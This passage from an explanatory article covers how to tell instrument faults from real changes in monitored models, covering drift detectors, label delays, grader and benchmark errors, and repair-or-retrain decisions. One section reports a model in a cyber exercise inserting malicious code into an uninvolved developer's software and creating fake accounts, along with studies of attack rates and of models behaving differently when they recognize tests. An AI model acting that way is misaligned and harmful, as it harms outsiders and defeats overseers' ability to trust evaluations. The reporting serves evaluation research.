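Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on records of medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconducting materials. When they simulated a move towards younger, better-educated patients in the medical data, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. They then simulated concept shifts and counted the records between the change and the alarm. The comparison method tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range. The last two columns show results under a looser guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average.

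| Data | WATCH | Tracking misses | WATCH, looser guarantee | Tracking misses, looser guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but under the looser one it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

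The researchers produced the concept shifts by altering the recorded outcomes, which in a real system would be a fault in the labels. WATCH correctly detected that the relation had changed, but it would have given the same result if the patients themselves had changed, so this result alone doesn't distinguish a label fault from a real change.

Another test mixed clean photographs with ones that had been slightly corrupted artificially, and WATCH raised about a third as many "unnecessary" alarms as the ordinary martingale. But pictures that are slightly too bright may come from a camera that has begun to fail, and its owner would want to know.

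In the first four versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that the p-values were independent under a wider range of conditions than they are. The fifth version adds the missing assumption, bag sufficiency, which requires that once we know which values have occurred, their order doesn't help predict the next one. They found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. Their counterexample has three yes-or-no observations and allows an average gain of 8.3% on a bet that should be fair, so the 1/c bound fails. The test for covariate shift satisfies the new assumption, and the experimental results stand.

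In practice, WATCH also keeps the set of earlier records fixed once it begins weighting, to save computation, so all later p-values share that set's chance errors. The 1/c bound then holds exactly only if the set's scores match their true distribution, which a finite sample can't guarantee.

### Faults and real changes that raise the same alarms

WATCH identifies the type of a shift, not its cause. The table applies WATCH's two alarms to examples from earlier sections, assuming each change is large enough to detect.

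| Cause | Example | Input alarm | Outcome alarm | Fault or real change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor bias | The thermometer reads 3 °C high | Yes | Yes | Fault |
| Random missing values, unflagged | A failed join sets half of all activity to zero | Yes | Yes | Fault |
| Random missing values, flagged | Failed joins rise from 5% to 50%, and the model receives a flag for each | Yes | No | Fault |
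| Changed population, mild | Hot days become more common | Yes | No | Real change |
| Changed population, extreme | The heat exceeds anything in the reference data | Yes | Yes | Real change |
| Changed behavior | Households buy air conditioners | No | Yes | Real change |
| Changed label definition | A hospital widens its criteria for a disease | No | Yes | Fault |

Every combination with at least one alarm can result from either a fault or a real change. A company that retrained whenever the outcome alarm sounded would therefore retrain on readings from a broken thermometer. If it did nothing when only the input alarm sounded, it would leave the join broken.

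The size of a drop in a model's performance also doesn't show whether the cause is a measurement fault or a real change. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two inputs that carry the same information. The model learns to rely on the one that is rarely missing. If that input then goes missing most of the time and the other becomes the one that is rarely missing, the model does hardly better than guessing the average, although nothing in the world has changed.

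Outcomes are more useful for testing a specific explanation. If the thermometer has a constant error, subtracting 3 °C from every reading should restore the old relation between temperature and demand on both hot and cold days. If households have bought air conditioners, the extra demand appears only on hot days, so no constant correction will fit. A warmer year in which people also happened to keep their homes 3 °C warmer could produce the same pattern as the faulty thermometer, but that is unlikely.

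### Diagnosing robots without waiting for outcomes

A robot may crash before anyone can label its data. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the model's outputs in place of true outcomes. In its main example, a simulated aircraft uses a camera to estimate its position and heading relative to the center of a runway. One martingale monitors the images and another monitors the estimates. The paper proposes diagnosing a degraded camera if only the images change, and a new environment if the estimates change too.

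Each martingale is a running bet that a neural network can tell old data from new. With the settings used, a correct answer from the network multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so the wealth needs at least 13 records to reach the alarm threshold of 100. The right alarm came after an average of 15 records for a noisy camera and 22 for a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for conformal martingales. There were no false alarms in 100 trials.

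The researchers then tried each remedy on each problem and measured the mean squared error of the estimates.

| Problem | Before the change | No action | Retrain, all data equal | Retrain, recent data first | Replace the camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy camera | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

Retraining halved the error from the noisy camera, so an engineer could easily conclude that the problem was a new environment. Replacing the camera at a new airport did almost nothing to reduce the error.

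Either kind of cause can set off both alarms. In a further test, camera noise set off the image alarm after 16 records and the estimate alarm after 26, because the model calculates its estimates from the noisy images. A new airport also set off both. The diagnosis therefore depended on which alarm went off first, and in these tests the first alarm was always the right one. Other causes could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Fog at a familiar airport might set off the image alarm first, and the operator would replace a working camera. If a camera were knocked sideways, the estimate alarm might go off first, and the operator would retrain the model on crooked images.

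More recent work tries to identify the faulty sensor. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) monitor a walking robot whose control software they can't inspect. They train a simpler model to imitate the robot's actions, then use it to find which sensor contributed most to any unusual corrections. In simulation, the method identified 27 of 37 sensor faults from recorded data. When used to detect and repair faults as the robot walked, it raised the number of successful walks from 259 to 382 out of 640. It never intervened in 64 runs without a fault, some of which included a hard push, so at least one kind of real disturbance did not trigger a false alarm. The researchers had chosen ten of the faults partly because the method did well on them in early tests.

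A robot can also gather evidence by moving. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a space robot that turns to help distinguish between explanations such as sensor damage and a moving scene. For instance, as the robot turned, a scratch on the lens would stay in the same place in the image, while an object outside would move across it.

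### Late outcomes

Most systems can't be tested this way, so their operators have to wait for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. They can estimate performance without outcomes in the meantime, but the paper warns that a common kind of estimate usually overstates performance after a concept shift, when the company most needs an alert.

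*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health model whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began when it received outcomes without delay, but with realistic delays of months to years, it raised none before the simulation ended.

Delay can also bias the evidence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that results are only out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the outcome and the model's decision. Otherwise, the early outcomes are a misleading sample. At the streaming company, a renewal is visible immediately, but a user counts as lost only after 30 days without one. If outcomes were used as they came in, hardly anyone with a recorded zero would seem to leave, and an analyst might blame the join. The company can avoid this by waiting until the full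 period has passed for everyone in the group.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some outcomes never arrive because an earlier decision prevents them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear in court. Researchers call such data selective labels.

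A change in who gets a label can look like concept shift. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that predict acute heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs), where doctors use the ECG and other information to decide whom to test. Suppose 100 patients have similar ECGs and 20 of them have the disease. If doctors test the 30 who look most ill and find 15 cases, the recorded rate is 50%. If the hospital later tests 60 and finds 18, the rate drops to 30%. The recorded relation between ECG and disease has changed, although the patients and their ECGs are the same.

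A lender has a similar problem if it sees repayments only on loans that its model approves. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. That costs money, but the sample would show whether the relation had changed for them too.

### Outcomes that change their meaning

China's early COVID-19 case counts reflected both a real epidemic and a changing case definition. Between 15 January and 3 March 2020, the health authorities issued seven versions of the guidelines that defined a case. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimate that three of the revisions increased the share of infections counted as cases by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. China had confirmed 55,508 cases by 20 February. The researchers estimate that the count would have been about 232,000 if the fifth version had applied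 from the start and there had been enough tests. One revision added more than 15,000 cases in a single day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*.

The growth in the counts overstated how fast the virus was spreading. Tsang and colleagues separated real growth from the effect of the new definitions by assuming that infections grew or shrank at a steady rate that changed only once, after the lockdown of 23 January, while the share of infections counted could jump with each new definition. This method depended on knowing when the definitions changed. If testing expanded at the same time, the estimated effect of the definitions would include some of the effect of testing.

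*Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* found a rise in severe sepsis that coincided with the country's switch to new diagnosis codes. But use of explicit sepsis codes was already rising before the switch, so the new codes can't explain the whole rise. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks drifted away from recorded rates for delirium and sepsis, where the labels came from diagnosis codes. The researchers suspect changes in coding, because the labels for their kidney-injury model came from laboratory values instead, but they did not test this.

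Replacing an AI model that assigns the labels can have the same effect as a new definition. A company that knows about either change doesn't need to wait for an alarm. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a revised fraud policy that changes the correct label for a past transaction. The company can apply the new policy to its reference data and compare again. If the apparent concept shift disappears, the policy explains it. A hospital could do the same with its new criteria if it had kept the test results and symptoms as well as the diagnosis.

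## When the measuring instrument is a benchmark or another AI model

When a company changes the grader for its chatbot, it can use the same check by applying the new grader to answers the chatbot gave before the change.

Companies that monitor general-purpose AI often need to check whether the measuring instrument has changed, because no sensor measures the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. They rely instead on AI graders, classifiers that flag harmful output, test suites and user complaints, and any of these can change while the model stays the same. The provider of an AI grader may update it without changing its name. An engineer may lower a classifier's threshold, or a benchmark's maintainers may correct its answer key. Users may complain more only because they have read that a model is getting worse.

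### The crossed comparison

Suppose the chatbot passed 80% of 1,000 test questions last spring and passes 74% now. In between, the company replaced both the model and the AI grader. It kept the old model's answers, so it can have each grader score both models' answers.

| | Old grader | New grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model's answers | 80 | 75 |
| New model's answers | 79 | 74 |

The new grader gives both sets of answers 5 points less than the old grader does, and the new model scores 1 point less than the old model with either grader. Five of the six lost points therefore come from the change of grader. If the company had restored the old model in response, the score would have risen only to 75.

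The remaining 1-point drop may be due to chance. Suppose the new grader fails 60 of the old model's answers that the old grader passed, and passes 10 that it failed. The net change is 50 answers, or 5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Suppose also that, under the old grader, the new model fails 80 questions that the old model passed and passes 70 that it failed. That is a net loss of 1 point with a standard error of 1.2, so the company has good evidence that the grader changed and almost none that the model did. The real standard errors may be larger, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports them as 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for a 60% understatement would raise the standard error of the grader comparison to about 2 points, and chance would still not easily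 explain a 5-point change.

### When the effects interact

The numbers don't always add up so neatly. Suppose the new grader had given the old answers 79 and the old grader had given the new answers 79. Each change alone then costs 1 point, but together they cost 6. The other 4 points arise only from the combination:

74 − 79 − 79 + 80 = −4

Shapley values average over the two orders of replacement, so they would assign 3 points to the model and 3 to the grader, which would hide what happened. Perhaps the new model puts formatting marks around its code, and the new grader runs each answer as it arrives, whereas the old grader removed the marks first. In that case, whether the model has got worse depends on what customers do with the code.

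In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues found a large interaction of this kind. They asked physicists to check six benchmarks, including PHYBench, whose automatic grader compares the written form of two formulas. In one problem, the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts, before and after the physicists corrected the grading and removed 13 flawed questions out of 100.

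| Model | Original PHYBench score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

A company that switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded a 20-point drop on the original benchmark, even though the two models score the same on the corrected version.

### What to keep

The company can't make the crossed comparison if it stores only the scores. It also needs to keep the full answers, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of each grader, including the grader's instructions. The settings matter because they include the test's limits, which are part of the measuring instrument. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computation changes its measured capability.

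If the old grader runs on another company's servers, it may become unavailable. Stored answers still make it possible to get three of the four scores, 80, 75 and 74, and attribute 5 points of the drop to the grader and 1 to the model. But without the fourth score, there is no way to tell whether the model's effect depends on which grader is used. Asking the old model the questions again is a poor substitute for storing its answers, because a model can answer differently each time.

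The comparison also doesn't reveal which grader is right. For that, the company needs an anchor set, a collection of answers that people have scored carefully. Let *a* be the share of answers that are really correct, *s* the share of correct answers that a grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

recorded score = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose that on the anchor set, the old grader passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while the new grader passes 90% and 15%. If 80% of the old model's answers are correct, the formula gives 80 for the old grader and 75 for the new one, as in the table. The old grader's score was accurate only because its two kinds of error canceled. The new grader is stricter but makes more mistakes overall, misjudging 11% of the old model's answers compared with the old grader's 8%.

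The formula also shows how much a fixed grader can distort a comparison between two models:

change in recorded score = (s − f) × change in a

For both graders *s* − *f* is 0.75, so the recorded fall of 1 point corresponds to a real fall of 1.3 points. A steady bias cancels when the two models are compared, but the grader's errors still make the change look smaller than it is. The formula works only if *s* and *f* are the same for both models, and on PHYBench they were not, so the anchor set has to include answers from the new model too.

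It also has to be fairly large. With 100 correct answers, a measured pass rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from 95%. Raters' standards can drift as well, so it helps to mix some old anchor answers in with the new ones without telling them which are which.

### Testing the instrument before using it

Kaplan applies similar checks to tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down or seeks resources it doesn't need. The same AI judge rates the model's answers before and after the model changes. Kaplan argues that the judge need not be perfect, because biases that stay the same cancel out when the ratings are compared. Kaplan makes an exception for changes in the model that the judge can't recognize. The argument is reasonable when the researcher controls the exact version of the judge.

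The first check is a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. The second check tests models that have been changed by known amounts. To find out how large a change had to be for the test to detect it, Kaplan trained two small open models on different mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice, with the harmful part ranging from 0% to 100%. Two of the three question sets had 30 questions each, with six wordings per question. The test measured zero change in unchanged models and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

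A single overall score would have missed the drift, because it was concentrated in particular tendencies. The test conditions mattered even more, as shown by Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, which can reason in writing before it answers. When it reasoned first, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but without reasoning they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A company that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore see a sudden decline, even though the judge and the model's parameters had not changed.

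### Correct answers that graders failed

The physics audit checked automatic grades against human judgment. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, experts reviewed 152 cases where GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They attributed four of the failures to the model and the other 148 to grading errors or to faulty questions and answer keys.

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, recorded a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 research-level challenges from CritPt. Ansari and colleagues audited 56 of these and derived their own solutions because they didn't have the official ones. With the questions unchanged, the model scored 82.6%. Repairing questions and dropping two raised this only to 87.5%. The smaller selection can't explain most of the gap, because the model would have scored only 40% in Artificial Analysis's test of those 56 challenges even if they had included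 every success the firm recorded. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the answer keys, the grading or the way the model took the test.

The corrected scores may be too high. For four of the six benchmarks, including the three based on public sources, the experts reviewed only questions where every attempt had failed. They could therefore find correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, but could not find wrong answers that it had marked correct.

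Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such problems in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics and turned symbolic answers into numbers, partly because an AI judge would have added another source of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. After the final runs, the researchers still found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions. Their answer key allows for the choices the models made, but they warn that other ambiguities may remain. Each problem is worth 2 percentage points, so three errors in the key could lower a score by 6 points.

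Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong. If a model solves half the problems, about 3% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct. If it solves 98%, that share rises to about 60%, so a change in its score may be due more to the key than to the model.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

In 2023 researchers and users disagreed about whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4.

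The prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the June version no longer provided. Without that request, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller fall. The June version called nearly every number composite, so its score depended mostly on the mix of primes and composites in the test. By the paper's figures, it would have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and almost 100% on a test with no primes.

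Formatting explains another part of the dispute. Chen and colleagues counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as delivered and passed its tests, so a correct program with stray text around it would fail. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 made more formatting mistakes in June. A developer who copied out the code by hand would hardly notice them, but software that ran the output automatically would stop working.

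A change in answer order probably also explains some of GPT-3.5's measured improvement. In March, the model tended to write "No" before reasoning its way to the correct answer, "Yes", and the test counted this as wrong. The June version reasoned first, and its accuracy on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The scoring rules were the same in both months, so a crossed comparison with those rules would attribute all of these changes to the models. That is correct, because the models did behave differently, but it doesn't show whether they had lost any ability. Chen and colleagues published the models' answers, so someone could check this by rescoring them with a grader that removes formatting and looks for the final conclusion.

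### A decline that looked like normal variation

Two years later, in August and early September 2025, users correctly reported that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline first looked like normal variation, but Anthropic traced it to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The Decoder reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer responses more often than it should have.

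The quality that users received had really changed, and their reports were a working instrument. The remedy was still a repair, because the monitored system itself had broken. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and deployed fixes by 12 September.

Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally, and said they were hard to pin down because they looked different on different platforms and models. Averages can also hide such bugs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. If the pass rate for those requests had dropped from 80% to 50%, the overall rate would have fallen by 4.8 points. With 1% of requests affected, it would have fallen by 0.3 points, too small a change to distinguish from noise in a 1,000-question test. A better check is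 to send the same questions through every platform and route, score all the answers with one grader, and compare the results by route.

### Tests that change behavior

Testing a language model may change its behavior if the model recognizes the test. This became a practical problem after an incident in July 2026, in which UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model tried to insert malicious code into an uninvolved developer's software and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs.

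UK AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), accompanies a full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). They placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why the other runs stopped before making an attempt.

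| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
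| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of 200 runs.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also recognized the test far more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs. Suppose a hypothetical model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't recognize a test and never attacks when it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, its recorded attack rate is 58.8%. If a later version recognizes 98% of them, the rate falls to 1.2%, although both versions would attack equally often in real use. A model that had become safer could produce the same low rate.

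According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the fall, while UK AISI can't rule out test awareness. Some evidence suggests that awareness isn't the main explanation. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But that finding may not hold for newer models or for long hacking tasks.

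A model can also recognize that its environment is simulated without suspecting that its conduct is being tested. This could raise the recorded attack rate, because attacking a fake target harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise against dismissing such attacks, because Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when it was real.

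### Separating better behavior from test awareness

One option is to compare only the runs where a model doesn't mention being tested, but there may be too few of them. If a model recognized the test in 98% of 300 runs, only 6 would remain, and finding no attacks in those 6 would be compatible with a true attack rate as high as 39%. Not mentioning a test is also weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time.

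A crossed comparison of models and test conditions would be more informative. Researchers could run Mythos 5 and a later model on the same tasks, once as realistically as possible and once after telling the model that the task tests its conduct. If Mythos 5 stops attacking when told, awareness alone could explain the fall, but if it keeps attacking, that explanation is less likely. If the later model attacks much more in the realistic version, the original score overstated its improvement. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of the test. Kaplan describes how Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently under test. The model then behaved as it did with real users.

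Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable substitute. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the developer was real and uninvolved. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of seven models often attacked despite answering that this would harm someone, but only three showed a clear mismatch when asked whether the developer was real.

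The grader needs checking as well. Opus 5 classified the behavior of all the models in the study, including its own. Using one grader throughout makes the comparison fairer, but Opus 5 might misjudge some models' behavior more often than others'. Researchers could test for this by having another grader classify the stored records of the same runs and having people rate a sample of them.

Records from ordinary use would help most in showing how models behave outside tests, provided the safeguards and kinds of task are similar. Future tests will also differ from the one that exposed the problem, because UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. If a new model behaves well under the new rules, researchers will need to run Mythos 5 under the same rules before they can attribute the improvement to the new model.

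## Choosing between repair, retraining and waiting

Experiments like these take time, and a deployed system keeps making decisions while its operators look for the cause of a change. The operators can do more than repair or retrain. Suppose T1 in the cold store has risen from 4 to 7 °C and nobody yet knows why.

| Option | In the cold store | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the instrument | Replace T1 | If the room has really warmed, food spoils while the company works on a good thermometer |
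| Substitute an estimate | Calculate the temperature from the cooling power, T = 20 − 2E | The estimate is wrong if the insulation has also changed |
| Retrain | Fit the model to recent readings | If T1 is faulty, the model learns its error |
| Fall back to a simpler system or a person | Use a fixed shelf life, or have a worker inspect the food | The company throws away good food or pays for more labor |
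| Hold and test | Keep the old model, stop retraining and check T1 | The old model may be wrong during the test |

The company can combine these options. It could stop retraining, base today's predictions on the cooling power and test T1 the same afternoon. The A321 crew also fell back to a simpler system when they turned off the second data unit.

### The cost of a wrong choice

The best option depends on how likely a fault is and how much each mistake costs. Suppose retraining on faulty readings costs 10, treating a real change as a fault costs 4, a check costs 1, and the correct action adds no cost. If the chance of a fault is 60%, the expected cost is 6 for retraining immediately, 1.6 for repairing immediately, and 1 for checking first, assuming the check identifies the cause correctly.

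| Action | If it is a fault | If the change is real | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain now | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Treat it as a fault now | 0 | 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Check first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Checking is cheapest, even though a fault is already the more likely explanation.

Suppose the result of the check is 20 times as likely under a real change as under a fault. The odds of a real change were 2 to 3 and are now 40 to 3, a probability of about 93%. The expected cost is now about 0.7 for retraining and about 3.7 for treating the change as a fault. The company should therefore retrain, although it first thought a fault more likely.

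The expected cost of checking is 1 if the check is never wrong. If it is wrong 1 time in 21, whichever explanation is true, its mistakes add 0.36 on average. The total of 1.36 is still slightly below 1.6.

Other costs or probabilities can change the answer. Each row below changes one number in the original example and again assumes a perfect check.

| Change to the example | Retrain | Treat as a fault | Check | Cheapest |
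| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of a fault is 90% | 9 | 0.4 | 1 | Treat as a fault |
| The chance of a fault is 5% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Retrain |
| A check costs 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 2 | Treat as a fault |
| Retraining on a fault costs only 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | Retrain |
| Treating a real change as a fault costs 20 | 6 | 8 | 1 | Check |

The fourth row could describe a company that can restore its old model within minutes, so making retraining easy to undo can help as much as a better diagnosis.

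With the original costs, a perfect check is cheapest whenever the chance of a fault is between 10% and 75%, so the company needs only a rough estimate of that chance. At exactly 75%, checking costs the same as going straight to the repair.

The longer a check takes, the more loss the problem causes in the meantime. If that loss is 0.2 a day, a perfect check is worthwhile only if it takes less than three days. A payment company that waits 120 days for outcomes can't use them for this decision.

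The example also leaves out the case where a fault and a real change happen together. The company should then usually repair the fault first, because it needs a working instrument to measure the real change and to collect good data for retraining.

### Tests that create new evidence

Operators can often tell a measurement fault from a real change sooner by intervening than by waiting. The streaming company did this with test accounts, for which it knew what the pipeline should record.

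A mixture of ice and water gives a thermometer a known input of 0 °C. If T1 reads 3 °C in it, T1 has a constant error. A thermometer that reads 75% too high would also show 7 °C at 4 °C, but it would read correctly in ice water because 75% of zero is zero, so the company needs to test T1 at a second known temperature too. It should also place a trusted thermometer beside T1 in the room, since damp or a bad connection might affect T1 only there.

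Some devices can recalibrate themselves while in use. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on small devices, describes a pressure sensor that uses occasional reference measurements to learn how to correct its readings. This is safer than learning from its own readings because the reference measurements don't share the sensor's error.

Swapping two sensors helps distinguish a sensor error from a real difference between their locations. Suppose thermometer T1 reads 7 and thermometer T2 reads 4, and a technician swaps them. If T1 still reads 7, T1 is wrong. If T2 now reads 7, T1's old position may really be warmer, or the cable there could be faulty if the technician moved only the thermometers.

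Engineers can run a similar exchange on software by replaying stored raw data from the reference period through the current pipeline and comparing the output with the original results. Any difference comes from the software or the tables it uses. But the replay can miss a fault that affects only new data. For example, if user identifiers have changed format, the old ones may still match. Running the new raw data through the old pipeline as well gives a crossed comparison, like the one for graders.

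People can also supply fresh labels. The streaming company could phone users with a recorded zero and ask whether they have listened recently. If the join failed at random for half of all users, 45 of every 55 recorded zeros, or 82%, belong to active listeners. If users really lost interest, perhaps 10% would say yes by mistake. One "yes" is therefore about 8 times as likely under a failed join as under a real loss of interest, and two are about 67 times as likely. It takes more calls to tell a failed join from the earlier mixed case, in which 55% of the recorded zeros belonged to active users, but about 50 would usually be enough.

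The company should choose these users at random. For a medical model, doctors would label a random sample of new scans without seeing the model's answers, since those answers could influence their judgment.

### How automatic adaptation learns a fault

Many systems adapt automatically without this investigation. Suppose a monitor compares T1's average today with its average over the previous 30 days, and raises an alarm if they differ by at least 0.5 °C. If T1 suddenly starts to read 3 °C high, the alarm sounds. But each day adds more faulty readings to the 30-day average, and after about 25 days the difference falls to 0.5 °C. The alarm soon stops, although T1 still reads 3 °C high.

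A slow fault may never raise the alarm. If T1's error grows by 0.01 °C a day, each day's average is only about 0.16 °C above the average of the previous 30 days. After 300 days, T1 reads 3 °C too high and the monitor has still not raised an alarm. A monitor that kept the first 30 days as its reference would have raised one after about two months.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates exactly how much warning such a monitor can give. The monitor raises an alarm when a reading exceeds a threshold *q*, then adjusts the threshold:

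new q = q + η(e − α)

Here *e* is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the intended alarm rate, and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each reading without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold settles where one reading in ten triggers an alarm.

A fault that suddenly raises the readings by 4 standard deviations of their noise produces 4/0.05 = 80 extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. After those alarms, the threshold has also risen by 4 and the alarm rate is back at 10%. If the readings instead rise by a small amount *c* at each step, the alarm rate increases only to α + c/η. In a simulation, a slow rise of 8 standard deviations never pushed the alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden rise of 4 pushed it to 26%. A normal alarm rate therefore shows that the threshold is adjusting as designed, but the instrument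 may still be faulty.

Atarmla also proves that no monitor using the record alone can reliably detect a fault that grows at up to twice the rate of real change the monitor must tolerate. Suppose it must tolerate real changes of up to 0.1 °C a day. If the room cools by 0.1 °C a day while T1's error grows by 0.2 °C a day, the record rises by 0.1 °C a day. A working thermometer in a room warming by 0.1 °C a day would produce the same record, so a monitor that rarely raises an alarm for real warming will also rarely raise one for this fault.

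A model that adapts quickly can also keep a separate error monitor from raising an alarm. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied a forest of decision trees that kept learning from new outcomes and replaced outdated trees, while a CUSUM test added up the forest's errors. After a simulated change that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, the test raised an alarm in none of 100 runs. When the researchers prevented the forest from replacing trees, the test raised an alarm in 49 runs.

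Larger changes were sometimes harder to detect because the forest recovered from them faster. At a more sensitive setting, the test missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. An even more sensitive setting detected most changes but gave too many false alarms on noisy data. Fast recovery helps if the change is real and the outcomes are correct. But if a hospital has changed its definition of a disease without telling the model's operators, the model will learn the new labels and the operators may never find out.

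### Correcting for sensors that drift

Sometimes repair is impractical, as when a company has thousands of cheap sensors in the field. Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, tested whether software could compensate for drift instead. They used 36 months of data from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases. They trained a classifier on the first two months of data to recognize the gases, then tested it on nine later batches without giving it any new labels.

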